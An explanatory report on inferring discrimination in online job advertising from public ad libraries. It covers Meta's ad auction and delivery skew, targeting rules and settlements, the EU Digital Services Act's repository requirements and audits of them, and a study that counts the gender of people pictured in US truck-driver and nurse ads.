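# Inferring discrimination from public ad libraries that withhold targeting and delivery data

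## How online ads reach people and where discrimination can enter

An ad library is a public, searchable collection of the ads on an online platform. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes one. For most ads outside Europe, it shows the ad's picture and text, but not whom the advertiser targeted, how much it spent or who saw the ad. Researchers, journalists and civil rights groups use the library to look for discrimination, mostly in job advertising, where US law has forbidden certain kinds of ad since the 1960s. This is difficult because discrimination can arise at several stages between an employer deciding to advertise and someone seeing the ad, and the library documents only one of them well.

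### From the employer to the screen

A haulage company that wants to advertise truck-driving jobs on Facebook has to declare that its ad concerns employment, because job ads run under special rules. It then makes the choices that *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) groups under ad creation. It picks an objective, such as maximizing views, clicks or completed applications. It supplies the creative, which is the visible content of the ad (image or video, headline, text and link). It also sets the targeting, which is its choice of who may see the ad, and a budget and period for the campaign. All the users who fit the targeting are the eligible audience.

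The company's part is then largely over. Delivery is the platform's algorithmic choice of which eligible users actually see the ad, and it happens one user at a time. Whenever someone scrolling through Facebook is about to reach a slot for an ad, Meta's system gathers the ads whose targeting includes that person and runs an auction among them. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes the calculation in words, and Nagaraj Rao and Korolova (2023), in *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook*, write it as an equation:

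total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The ad with the highest total value appears on the screen, and each showing counts as one impression. The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants. The estimated action rate is the predicted likelihood that this person will take that action, such as clicking through to the application form. Ad quality is a score that falls when people hide or report the ad, or when the ad has features that Meta penalizes, such as sensational language.

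According to Meta, machine learning models produce the action rate and the quality score. The models estimate the action rate from the person's behavior on and off Facebook, the content of the ad, the time of day and past interactions between people and ads. Instagram tells its users that the models improve as more people view an ad and respond to it, so the estimates also shift as a campaign runs. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova count the bid as machine-learned too, because Facebook calculates it for the advertiser from the advertiser's budget and bidding strategy. This is consistent with Meta's account, since the advertiser sets the limits and software usually picks the amount for each auction. Meta also applies a "pacing multiplier" to the calculation, which speeds up or slows down an ad's delivery so that its budget lasts for the intended period.

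This arithmetic can separate men from women. Suppose the haulage company bids $2 per click and its ad has a quality score worth $0.01. If the model predicts a 3% chance that a particular man will click, the ad's total value for him is 2 × 0.03 + 0.01, or $0.07. If it predicts a 1% chance for a particular woman, the total is $0.03. When the best rival ad has a total value of $0.05 for both, only the man sees the truck ad, even though his predicted chance of clicking is just three times hers. If the predictions differ in the same way for most men and women in the area, hardly any women will see the ad.

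The same split can occur when both users have the same predicted chance of clicking. If that chance is 2%, the truck ad is worth $0.05 in each auction. If other advertisers compete harder for women, the top rival ad might be worth $0.06 in her auction and $0.04 in his, so the truck ad again wins only his. Ali and colleagues found a market effect of this kind. Identical ads aimed at an identical audience reached over 55% men on very low budgets and under 45% men on high ones. Both versions of the example can occur without anyone at the haulage company or Meta wanting an audience of men.

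### Three points of entry

An ad's creative can carry a discriminatory message. The clearest example is an ad headed "men wanted", and US law prohibits job ads that indicate a preference by sex, race or age, among other traits. Pictures are harder to judge. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova draw on research into recruitment websites, which suggests that job seekers infer from the people pictured whether they would belong, and use that to decide whether to apply. A discriminatory creative harms people who do see the ad. For example, a woman who sees photographs of only male drivers may conclude that the company is not looking for her and scroll on.

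Targeting can exclude people earlier, by keeping them out of the auction altogether. In 2016 ProPublica reporters placed housing ads on Facebook that shut out users with particular "ethnic affinities", the platform's label for inferred cultural interests. Employers also used the targeting tools to exclude people. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova cite earlier findings of ads that a software company, a moving company and a police department aimed only at men, and of ads for financial analysts aimed only at users aged 25 to 36. In September 2018 several women and a trade union, the Communications Workers of America, filed charges over sex discrimination in job ads, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019) lists this as one of five legal actions. According to the ACLU, the charges named ten employers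 besides Facebook and concerned ads that no woman on the platform could have received.

Delivery can skew an ad's audience even when the advertiser targets broadly. Skew is the difference between a group's share of an ad's viewers and its share of a stated comparison population. *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi, 2022), a charge filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes an ad for truck drivers around Durham and Raleigh in North Carolina. The ad was open to all genders from age 18, but Facebook showed it to an audience of 94% men and 5% women. According to the charge, women make up 54% of the Facebook users interested in job hunting. The charge is an advocate's document, and its 54% describes job hunters on Facebook in general, not the eligible audience around Durham. But the audience figures are Facebook's own, and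 no plausible local difference would explain the gap between 54% and 5%.

Meta's 2023 paper divides the subject differently, into targeting, the inputs to delivery, and the outcomes of delivery. The inputs are the data fed to the models, which may include protected traits or proxies for them. Outcomes are a separate category because removing those traits and proxies does not guarantee an even audience. If women have had fewer role models in physics and click less often on ads for physics careers, a model with no field for gender can still learn to show them fewer of those ads. Meta's scheme leaves out the ad's message, although it is the only one of the four that an outsider can inspect directly.

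US law applies two concepts of discrimination throughout this process. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when an employer restricts a job ad to men. Disparate impact means that a practice neutral on its face burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. The plaintiffs in the cases that Facebook settled in 2019 made this kind of allegation when they said that confining ads to a narrow geographic area could have an adverse effect by race or national origin.

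One creative can accompany any mixture of these problems. Suppose the haulage company's ad shows a man at the wheel above a plain text about pay and hours, and that half the adults on Facebook in the region are women. The company might open the ad to every adult there, or restrict it to an uploaded list of past applicants, of whom one in ten is a woman. Delivery might then follow the eligible audience or depart from it. These are invented figures for the four results:

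| Targeting | Women in the eligible audience | Delivery | Women among the viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults in the region | 50% | Proportionate | 50% |
| All adults in the region | 50% | Skewed toward men | 5% |
| List of past applicants | 10% | Proportionate | 10% |
| List of past applicants | 10% | Skewed toward men | 2% |

Someone who finds the ad in the library sees the same man and the same text in all four cases. If the photograph showed an empty truck or a woman driver instead, the message would change, perhaps from objectionable to harmless, but all four results would still be possible. When the ad is targeted at the applicant list and delivered proportionately, the viewers match the eligible audience exactly. The skew measured against that audience is therefore zero, even though nine in ten viewers are men.

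### Why attention moved to images and delivery

Ad libraries were built for purposes other than detecting discrimination. Facebook's *Updates to Our Ad Transparency and Authorization Efforts* gives foreign interference in elections as the reason for the company's transparency measures. The US political ads in its library date from May 2018, according to Social Science One's *Facebook Ad Library*. That month, the advocacy group Upturn (2018) objected that an archive of only political ads, without data on the audiences they reach, would leave the public unable to diagnose discriminatory advertising. Facebook expanded the library to all ads on its platforms in March 2019, which resolved the part of the objection about covering only political ads. Shukla (2019) announced the change in *A Better Way to Learn About Ads on Facebook*.

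Civil rights litigation gave ad libraries another purpose, which was to let people find ads they had not been shown. The settlements of March 2019 required Facebook to create a page where users could search all current US housing ads, and Meta later did the same for job and credit ads. A woman whom an employer had left out of its audience could then at least look for the vacancy, and for that she needed only the ad, not a breakdown of who saw it. Election scrutiny required audience data as well, so Meta publishes it for issue ads, those it classes as about social issues, elections or politics, but has withheld it for most job ads.

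The settlements also limited advertisers' targeting options. Sandberg (2019), in *Doing More to Protect Against Discrimination in Housing, Employment and Credit Advertising*, announced that advertisers could no longer target these ads by age, gender or ZIP code, or by any detailed option that appeared to relate to a protected class. The rules took effect in the United States on 4 December 2019, in Canada a year later and in Europe in December 2021. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for developers updated in May 2026, gives the current rules. A job ad must be open to all genders and to everyone aged 18 and over. In the United States and Canada, any location an advertiser selects must cover a radius of at least 15 miles. Advertisers may not exclude locations or interests, and they may not use "lookalike" audiences, which Meta assembles from people who resemble an advertiser's existing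 customers.

The rules still have gaps. They depend first on advertisers declaring that an ad is a job ad, though Meta also uses human reviewers and machine learning to catch those who don't. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova point out that in 2022 advertisers could still use stand-ins for racial categories and upload their own lists of people. But the crudest method was gone, because an employer who honestly declared a job ad could no longer select men as its audience.

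Attention then turned to how ads were delivered after targeting. When the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook in 2019 of enabling housing discrimination, the company replied that the agency had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery systems played a part. The same year, Ali and colleagues reported that ads they had run with neutral targeting reached audiences skewed by gender and race, partly because of the ads' images. In June 2022 the federal government sued. Its complaint, as summarized in the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, alleged that the algorithms that determined who received housing ads relied in part on protected characteristics.

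Under the settlement of that case, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which it designed to cover job and credit ads as well as housing ads. The system estimates each group's share of the eligible audience from recent ad impressions. As the ad runs, the system periodically measures the group's share of the impressions delivered so far and subtracts the estimated share from it. If the two differ, it adjusts the pacing multiplier so that the ad wins more auctions for some users and fewer for others. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) notes that showing an ad less to the favored group closes the gap as well as showing it more to everyone else does, so Meta could meet its targets without helping the other groups. The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. In an October 2026 interview published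 by Anadolu Agency, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, the Dutch lawyer Berty Bannor said that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found sex discrimination in the way Meta shows job ads.

Neither remedy covers the creative, so an ad could still use a photograph that discourages women from applying. The 2019 rules restrict targeting. The newer system corrects impressions, but it takes the eligible audience as its standard, so it would not correct the haulage company's applicant list. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova also argue that pictures can replace the forbidden targeting options. An employer who wants only men can fill its ads with pictures of men, and the delivery algorithm, which uses the image to help predict who will respond, may then show the ads to men. The two researchers call this "almost analogous" to targeting that group outright. How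 close the analogy is depends on how strongly the people in a picture affect delivery, which has to be tested by experiment.

Pictures are also of practical interest because the library displays them. A researcher can count the men and women in a thousand job ads without Meta's cooperation, but can't see whom the employer targeted or who saw the ads. Such a count is useful to the extent that the researcher can infer targeting and delivery from the creative alone.

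## What an ad library records and what it leaves out

Whether Meta publishes targeting and audience data for an ad depends mainly on where people saw it and on whether Meta classes it as an issue ad. If the haulage company advertised its jobs in the Netherlands instead of the United States, anyone could look up how many men and women the ad reached.

Anyone can search the library on its website, and authorized users can also use their own software to retrieve ads in bulk through an application programming interface (API). Meta's *Archived Ad*, the API's developer documentation as of August 2026, lists the fields that an ad's record can contain and the ads for which each field is available. Meta's *Ad Library Tools* explains how long ads stay in the library.

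### Three ads in Meta's library

The table applies those two documents to a job ad seen only in the United States, a US issue ad, and an ad that reached people in the EU.

| Information | Ordinary US job ad | US issue ad | Ad delivered in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dates | Start date | Start and end dates | Start and end dates |
| Inactive ads | No | Yes, for seven years | Yes, for one year after the last impression |
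| Spending | No | In ranges | No |
| Targeting | No | Ad by ad only for approved researchers | Age, gender and location |
| Reach | No | Impressions, in ranges | Estimated number of accounts |
| Audience by age and gender | No | Yes | Yes, for each country |
| Bulk access through the API | No | Yes | Yes |

The library shows the US job ad's picture or video, text and link, the Facebook Page that ran it, and the Meta platforms on which it appeared. The ad leaves the library when it stops running. Meta's *Ad Library API* describes a filter for employment ads, but the API returns an ad that reached nobody in the EU only if it is an issue ad. A request for US job ads would therefore return an international recruiter's ad that some people in Ireland also saw, but not the haulage company's ad. The age and gender breakdown for the recruiter's ad would count the Irish accounts but not the American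 ones. Researchers who want ordinary US job ads have to collect them from the website while the ads are running.

The US issue ad has a much fuller record. It lists who paid and breaks down the accounts reached by region, six age bands and three gender labels (male, female and unknown). Spending and impressions appear only as ranges, so an ad listed at $1,000 to $5,000 and 100,000 to 200,000 impressions may have cost anywhere from $5 to $50 per thousand impressions. Meta also estimates how many accounts fit the advertiser's criteria. This is the closest the library comes to describing the eligible audience, but the estimate isn't broken down by gender. A researcher can therefore see that 70% of an issue ad's viewers were men, but not whether men made up 50% or 70% of the users who could have seen it.

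Meta's account of targeting for issue ads is less clear. *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) says that everyone can see targeting information for these ads in the library, but the API's three targeting fields do not cover US issue ads. Meta keeps the detailed data in a separate Ad Targeting dataset, open to researchers it approves. The dataset covers issue ads in more than 120 countries since August 2020.

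For an ad delivered in the EU, the library shows the ages, genders and locations that the advertiser selected, including any locations it excluded. The gender field can be women, men or all. The library also lists the ad's payer, beneficiary and estimated total reach in the EU. Meta's *Age Country Gender Reach Breakdown* documents a further field, which divides the reach in each country by age and gender. Reach is counted in Accounts Center accounts. People can link their Facebook and Instagram profiles in Accounts Center, so someone who keeps the two separate may be counted twice. Suppose the haulage company's Dutch ad has "all" in the gender field and reached 20,000 accounts, 18,000 of them belonging to men. An outsider can then see the imbalance directly and rule out the simplest explanation, that the company used the gender setting to exclude women.

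None of these records contains race. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, notes in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that EU law bars platforms from presenting ads based on profiling with special categories of data, which include racial and ethnic origin but not sex. Researchers can therefore use the fullest version of Meta's library to study sex and age discrimination, but to study racial discrimination they need another way to estimate who saw an ad.

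For ads delivered in the United Kingdom, Meta publishes the same targeting fields and breakdown by age and gender as in the EU, but not the field for payers and beneficiaries. NetLab UFRJ's *Threads*, part of a comparison by a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, describes the UK library as covering all types of ad from the past year. Meta's documents are inconsistent about whether the API returns non-issue ads that ran only in the UK, because the rule for such ads mentions only the EU. Meta discloses about as little about job ads in Brazil as in the United States. It publishes targeting and audience data in Brazil only for issue ads. According to NetLab UFRJ, other Brazilian ads are visible only while they run, and researchers cannot extract them systematically.

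Meta no longer runs issue ads in the EU. Sours (2025), in *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, announced that they would end on 6 October 2025 because of a new EU law on political advertising. Google stopped too, and Indicator, a publication on digital investigations, reported that the company deleted its whole archive of EU political ads without warning. Meta's library is also losing US issue ads, but more slowly. It keeps them for seven years, so the oldest, from May 2018, began to disappear in 2025. Who Targets Me's *The disappearing ad library* criticizes this limit as arbitrary, since keeping the data longer would cost Meta almost nothing.

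### What Article 39 requires

The European fields reflect the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law that has applied in full since February 2024. Its Article 39 covers "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. They must keep a public repository of their ads, which people can search by several criteria and through an API, and must leave each ad there for a year after it last appears. For each ad, the repository has to include:

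- the content, including the product, service or brand;
- the person or organization on whose behalf the ad appears, and whoever paid for it;
- the period in which it ran;
- whether the ad was meant for particular groups, and the main parameters used to include or exclude them;
- the total number of users reached and, where applicable, totals by country for the groups that the ad specifically targeted.

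Platforms must also include posts that users have declared to be commercial, and make reasonable efforts to keep the information accurate and complete. The required information does not include the amount spent, so an ordinary European ad has no spending field.

Article 39 requires platforms to disclose more about targeting than about delivery. An employer who opens a job ad to everyone has not specifically targeted men or women, so on a literal reading the platform must publish the total number of people reached in each country but not a count by gender. Meta publishes the gender count anyway. It is the most useful field for detecting skewed delivery, but Article 39 may not require it.

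The act's preamble goes further, with Recital 95 calling for "both information about targeting criteria and delivery criteria". *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an explicit requirement to show what the advertiser chose and what the platform's optimization added. That reading fits the law's purpose, but a platform could answer that recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law without creating duties of their own, and that the article mentions only the parameters for reaching intended groups.

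### What users learn about the same ads

Article 26 of the same act also requires platforms to let users find out the main parameters that led to them seeing an ad. Platforms do this in notices usually headed "Why am I seeing this ad?". A notice might explain that the advertiser wanted to reach people aged 25 to 40, or that the user had interacted with posts about household goods. Only the person who receives the ad sees the notice, so it cannot replace a public library. But researchers can collect notices from volunteers and check the library against them.

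Benzaamia and colleagues compared the targeting explanations shown to users with the public repositories' entries for the same ads. They used 48,511 explanations from users in Germany who had installed the browser extension Who Targets Me. Of these, 38,011 came from Facebook and dated from September 2017 to March 2025. The rest came from Instagram, YouTube and X, for which the researchers sampled 500 ads a month from September 2024 to March 2025. They drew a Facebook sample of the same size for comparison. Software sorted the explanations into seven types of targeting by looking for characteristic phrases. The researchers then searched for the sampled ads in the repositories.

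The notices varied greatly in quality. About 99% of the explanations on Facebook and Instagram gave specific values, such as an age range, as did 77% on X. On YouTube, 99% gave only a broad reason such as "your activity". Instagram attributed 56% of its explanations to the advertiser's choices and 33% to Meta's inferences about the user. X attributed 89% to the advertiser and none to its own algorithm. On YouTube, 84% did not specify who had made the decision.

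The researchers also tested whether YouTube's notices were complete. They set up four new profiles with different privacy settings and ran 60 searches on each, for phrases such as "rent a car". Eleven ads appeared for all four profiles. The notices for the profile with personalization and search history switched on listed "search terms" as a reason for these ads, while the notices for the other profiles listed only the time of day and general location. The same searches had preceded the same ads, so the most likely explanation is that search terms mattered every time and YouTube disclosed them selectively. When a notice and a repository disagree, the notice may therefore be wrong, which limits what comparing the two can establish.

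Since 2023, Facebook's notices have distinguished more clearly between the advertiser's criteria and Meta's inferences, but they have dropped details such as employers and schools and no longer give the source of the data. Benzaamia and colleagues connect these changes to the growing role of algorithms in choosing audiences. If employers leave more of that choice to Meta, even a perfect record of their targeting will explain less about who saw their ads.

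### Fields that are absent

Benzaamia and colleagues found 580 of the sampled Facebook and Instagram ads in Meta's library. The age and gender targeting listed there matched the user's notice for every ad. For 17% of the Instagram ads, the library gave a more precise location than the notice, such as the city of Bielefeld instead of just Germany. The targeting information that Meta does publish therefore seems reliable.

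But the library published only age, gender and location. Among the notices for these ads, 422 cited interests or behavior, 15 cited a resemblance to existing customers, 11 cited past contact with the advertiser and 5 cited an uploaded list. None of this appeared in the library. On Instagram, 97% of explanations about interests or behavior described Meta's own inferences, so most of the 422 omissions probably concern delivery, which only the recital mentions. The other 31 concern audiences that advertisers had chosen, which the article's wording covers much more clearly.

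Uploaded lists are a small category in this sample, but they make job ads harder to interpret. Suppose the haulage company had aimed its Dutch ad at past applicants, nine in ten of them men. The library would still show "all" for gender and an audience that was 90% male. It would show the same if the company had opened the ad to everyone and Meta's delivery had favored men. A researcher could therefore mistake "all" for proof that the employer's targeting was neutral. One who knows that the library leaves out this field can consider both explanations, or calculate how much each could contribute.

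Other platforms leave different gaps. *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), by the Austrian Institute for Applied Telecommunications (ÖIAT), assesses four repositories as of April 2026 against 13 criteria drawn from Article 39. It concludes that none complied fully, with Meta coming closest and Snapchat doing worst. The table also includes X, based on what Benzaamia and colleagues found about a year earlier.

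| Repository | Targeting information | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Age, gender and location, with values | By keyword or advertiser |
| Google | Broad categories, without values | By advertiser or web address |
| TikTok | Age, gender, country, audience lists, interests and interactions | By keyword or advertiser, often unreliable |
| Snapchat | Age and gender, with values | By the advertiser's exact username |
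| X | Detailed criteria, without labels | By advertiser |

The search column matters as much as the targeting column, because nobody can look for truck-driving jobs in Google's repository without already knowing which companies advertise them. Google also discloses that an advertiser used "demographic info" but not whether that meant gender, age or something else. ÖIAT found exact reach figures at Meta and Snapchat but only ranges at TikTok and Google, and Google requires a separate query for each of the 27 EU countries. LinkedIn, an obvious place to look for job ads, is also a very large platform under the act, with the same duties, but neither ÖIAT nor Benzaamia and colleagues tested its repository.

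The two evaluations disagree about Meta because they used different methods. ÖIAT checked whether entries contained specific parameters, found that they did, and rates Meta's targeting information as compliant. Benzaamia and colleagues compared the entries with what users had seen and consider the repository seriously deficient. Their comparison is the better test of whether anything is missing.

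### Ads that are missing

A library can also omit entire ads. Benzaamia and colleagues had usable identification numbers for 351 of the sampled Facebook ads and found 181 in Meta's library, so 48% were missing. On Instagram, they found 399 of 438, with 9% missing. They searched within a year of the ads' appearance, so the legal limit on storage could not explain the gaps. They could not establish the cause, but suggested that the library may be incomplete or that Meta may remove some entries early.

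The 48% figure is weak evidence that half of all Facebook ads are missing from the library. Facebook and Instagram share a library, so a general fault in it should affect both to a similar degree, but the Instagram figure is only 9%. The browser extension collected the two sets of ads differently. It intercepted data passing between Facebook and the browser, but read Instagram's ads from the page itself. The researchers acknowledge gaps and missing metadata in what it collected, so some of the Facebook ads may be in the library under a number that the researchers did not have. The Instagram figure is easier to trust, and even 9% is a substantial loss from a public record that is supposed to be complete.

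ÖIAT ran into the same kind of problem when it searched for ads its staff had seen in their feeds. Staff could not find most of the Snapchat ads. Meta's search was among the more stable, but ads that staff had found before sometimes disappeared, and searching for a phrase from an ad did not reliably bring it up. The second fault is harder to notice, since a researcher who relies on keywords will count the ad as nonexistent even though it is in the library.

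The effect of missing ads on an estimate depends on why they are missing. Suppose employers run 1,000 job ads in a region and 100 of them picture only men. If half of all the ads vanish regardless of their content, a researcher finds about 50 such ads among 500, and the share is still 10%. The estimate is less precise but not biased. If Meta instead removes 80 of the 100 after complaints, and no other ads, the researcher finds 20 among 920, or about 2%. A larger sample would not correct this, because the removed ads would be missing from it too.

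Selective removal is a realistic concern. ÖIAT cites Reuters reporting on Meta's internal documents as an indication that the company deliberately removed fraudulent ads from the library so that outside checks would find fewer of them. That reporting concerned scams, and there is no comparable evidence for job ads. Meta's API has an option to show content that the company took down for breaking its rules, which helps with European ads and issue ads. But a US job ad leaves the library when it stops being active, whether because Meta removed it or because the vacancy was filled.

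### Fields that mislead

A false or ambiguous entry can do more harm than a blank one, because the reader has no reason to look further. Benzaamia and colleagues bought a YouTube campaign aimed at users in France, selected no criteria except location, which Google requires, and let the system choose suitable audiences. Google's repository nevertheless listed geographical location, demographic information and contextual signals as the advertiser's selections.

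One explanation is that Google's optimization had used demographic and contextual information and the repository attributed its use to the advertiser. The other is that nobody had used it and the entry was wrong. Google could argue that an advertiser who switches on automatic optimization has accepted whatever criteria it applies. Even so, someone who saw "demographic info" beside a job ad would suspect the employer of choosing applicants by age or sex, when the employer might have excluded nobody. The difference matters in discrimination law because a deliberate restriction by the employer could be disparate treatment, while an audience that Google's software narrowed raises a separate question about Google. The experiment involved a single campaign, so it shows that such errors happen but not how common they are.

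Some entries in Google's repository also omitted criteria that its notices had shown to users, unlike the entry in the experiment, which listed criteria that nobody had selected. Benzaamia and colleagues could confidently match only 189 YouTube ads to repository entries. Of the matched ads whose notices cited interests or behavior, 42% had no corresponding category in the repository.

X's repository is also misleading because it lists targeting criteria without labels, so "computer games" might be an interest, a topic or a keyword. The criteria often differed from those in users' notices when the researchers could compare them. One user's notice cited an interest in data centers, while the repository listed laptop and desktop computers. Across the 1,458 ads they matched, the repository left out 68% of the interest-based targeting shown in users' notices, 93% of the uploaded lists and 99%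 of the targeting by resemblance to other users, but age, gender and location agreed almost perfectly. The researchers wanted to repeat their Google experiment on X, but the company did not approve their advertiser account during the study.

The fields naming an ad's payer and beneficiary can also be unreliable. ÖIAT found that advertisers on all four platforms can enter whatever they like. Google and Meta offer identity verification, but many advertisers can still run ads without it. If a recruitment agency named itself instead of the employer, a researcher counting ads by employer would assign them to the wrong company. Meta's start and end dates may also differ from the actual delivery dates, because Meta defines them as the times when the advertiser wants delivery to begin and stop.

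### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission, which enforces the act against very large platforms, has acted on ad repositories in two cases. In May 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok's repository broke the law because it lacked information on what the ads contained, whom they targeted and who paid for them, and because its search function was inadequate. On 5 December 2025 the Commission accepted TikTok's binding commitments to show full ads with their links, update entries within 24 hours, publish targeting criteria and demographic totals for the people reached, and add search filters. The deadlines ran from two to twelve months. When ÖIAT checked in April 2026, after the earliest deadline had passed, it found none of these changes in place.

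X refused to settle this way, and the Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025, partly over its ad repository. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave it six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X is contesting the fine in court, and BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026) reported in September that the United States had asked to intervene on X's side. Meta faces formal proceedings over misleading ads, political content and researchers' access to data, but as of ÖIAT's May 2026 brief, the Commission had not found that Meta's ad library broke Article 39.

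More repositories are on the way because in August 2026 the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms and ChatGPT as a very large search engine. All three must comply with the act, including its rules on ad transparency, by the end of December 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

The Commission is also preparing technical guidelines for ad repositories. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026) reported that the Commission would take evidence from researchers, journalists and companies until 2 December. ÖIAT has recommended that the Commission require keyword search across the full text of ads and arrange independent checks that the ads users see appear in the repositories. The guidelines could also settle whether platforms must distinguish their own delivery choices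 from the advertiser's. They would not cover a job ad that runs only in the United States.

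## Collecting job ads and coding the people in them

In January 2023, Nagaraj Rao and Korolova collected the images in US job ads for truck drivers and nurses from the library's website. Thousands of ads for both jobs were running. About 92% of US truck drivers were men, and 88% of nurses were women. They wanted to know how many employers pictured only the majority sex.

### Finding the ads

The library has no list of employers, so the researchers searched by keyword. They tried singular and plural forms, with and without quotation marks, and kept whichever returned the most ads. The library's website does not load every result when a search finds more than a few hundred ads, so a single search for "truck driver" would have missed many. The researchers limited the search to employment ads with still images and split it into 26, from "truck driver a" to "truck driver z", so that each search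 returned fewer ads. They did the same for "nurses".

The researchers used these searches to find advertisers. For each advertiser in the results, they recorded its Facebook Page ID, searched for that Page and downloaded the images from all its active job ads. If the haulage company had ten job ads running and only one contained the words "truck driver", they would still have obtained all ten. This step can also bring in the company's ads for mechanics or office staff, which someone then has to recognize as ads for different jobs.

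Employers reuse pictures, so the next step was to remove duplicates. Software converted each image into a short code, called a hash, and images with matching codes were treated as duplicates. This reduced the 4,196 images from truck advertisers to 2,741, and the 2,148 from nurse advertisers to 1,581.

Removing copies changes what a count measures. Suppose the haulage company runs ten ads, nine with the same photograph of a man and one with a photograph of a woman. Half of its distinct images show a woman, but one in ten of its ads does. Counting distinct images shows which pictures the company chose, while counting ads shows how often it used them. Neither count shows how many people saw each picture.

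The researchers then coded each distinct image for whether it contained people and, if so, their perceived gender. They ignored anyone who was clearly not doing the advertised job, such as a nurse's patients or a driver's family at home. Crowdworkers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, checked the coding, so two different people coded every image. If the coders could not agree on an advertiser's images, or could not tell the gender of everyone in them, the researchers dropped the advertiser. The usual problems were blur, avatars and objects hiding part of the person. They dropped 47 of 446 truck advertisers and 58 of 360 nurse advertisers.

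### How many employers pictured only one sex

Of the remaining truck advertisers, 159 showed at least one person in the job, and 90 of these (57%) showed only men. Of the 259 nurse advertisers whose ads showed people, 108 (42%) showed only women. Just five truck advertisers showed only women, and just four nurse advertisers showed only men.

These percentages leave out employers whose ads showed no people, who were far more common in trucking. Many truck ads picture only the truck, and 240 of the 399 truck advertisers had no people in any image, compared with 43 of the 302 nurse advertisers. Among all advertisers, 23% in trucking showed only men and 36% in nursing showed only women, which reverses the order of the two occupations. The published percentages describe whom employers picture when they picture anyone, but the lower figures are the right measure of how common the practice is among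 employers.

The results also vary with the number of distinct images an advertiser used, including images without people:

| Distinct images | Truck advertisers showing people | Of these, only men | Nurse advertisers showing people | Of these, only women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 25 (76%) | 64 | 45 (70%) |
| 2–5 | 59 | 42 (71%) | 107 | 48 (45%) |
| 6–9 | 28 | 13 (46%) | 49 | 8 (16%) |
| 10–14 | 10 | 6 (60%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
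| 15 or more | 29 | 4 (14%) | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| All | 159 | 90 (57%) | 259 | 108 (42%) |

Much of the decline would occur even if employers with more pictures cared no more about balance than the others, because each additional picture is another chance to show a woman. If every picture at every company had an 80% chance of showing a man, independently of the others, a company with one picture would show only men 80% of the time, a company with five pictures 33% of the time and a company with fifteen 4% of the time. The 57% figure therefore depends partly on how many small advertisers are in the sample.

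For large advertisers, the share of images showing each sex is more informative than whether an advertiser shows only one. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova separately examined advertisers with at least 15 distinct images, including at least five showing people. Only two of these 40 advertisers used one sex exclusively. But men appeared in 415 of the 503 images with people from truck advertisers (83%), and women appeared in 270 of the 380 from nurse advertisers (71%). Whether such shares are suspicious depends on the benchmark, and they do not by themselves establish an employer's intent.

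Excluding every advertiser with an unclear picture also affects the headline figures. Suppose all 47 excluded truck advertisers had people in their ads. The share showing only men would fall from 57% to 44% if they all showed both sexes, and rise to 67% if they all showed only men. The corresponding range for nurse advertisers is 34% to 52%. The true figures are more likely to be below the published ones than above them, because advertisers with many pictures are more likely to have an unclear one and less likely to show only one sex.

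### Employers the searches miss

A keyword search finds only employers who use the keyword. A company that asks for "CDL holders", meaning people with a commercial driver's license, may never write "truck driver". Nagaraj Rao and Korolova note that their searches could also have missed ads in which "nurses" was the only word or was followed only by digits or symbols. Meta's phrase search is also unreliable and misses other ads.

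Searching by advertiser recovers many of the ads that the keyword search misses, but mainly those from employers with many ads. If each ad has an even chance of containing the keyword, an employer with one ad has a 50% chance of entering the sample, and an employer with five has a 97% chance. The missing employers therefore probably have few ads. Such employers more often picture a single sex, so missing them would make the headline figures too low. Excluding unclear cases probably makes the figures too high. Finding out which error is larger would require a full list of employment advertisers. The researchers asked platforms to provide one, along with a label for each ad's industry and an archive of past ads.

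A more troubling gap is that the filter for employment ads misses job ads that employers did not declare and Meta did not detect. An employer that avoided the label could also have avoided the targeting rules, so the filter may leave out some of the ads most likely to discriminate. Searching all ads for the same keywords would recover some of them, but the researcher would have to discard unrelated ads, such as those for truck parts and nursing uniforms. The study also excluded videos, so an employer that pictured only men in still images could have shown women in its videos.

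### Why long-running ads dominate a snapshot

Anyone who collects US job ads on a single day gets a snapshot of the ads then active. When employers launch ads at a steady rate, the number of ads of one kind in a snapshot is:

ads in the snapshot = ads launched per day × days each ad runs

Suppose that every day employers launch one ad that will run for 30 days and another that will run for 3. A snapshot of the library on any given day then contains 30 ads of the first kind and 3 of the second. If all the long-running ads show men and all the short-running ones show women, 91% of the ads in the snapshot show men, even though employers launched equal numbers of each.

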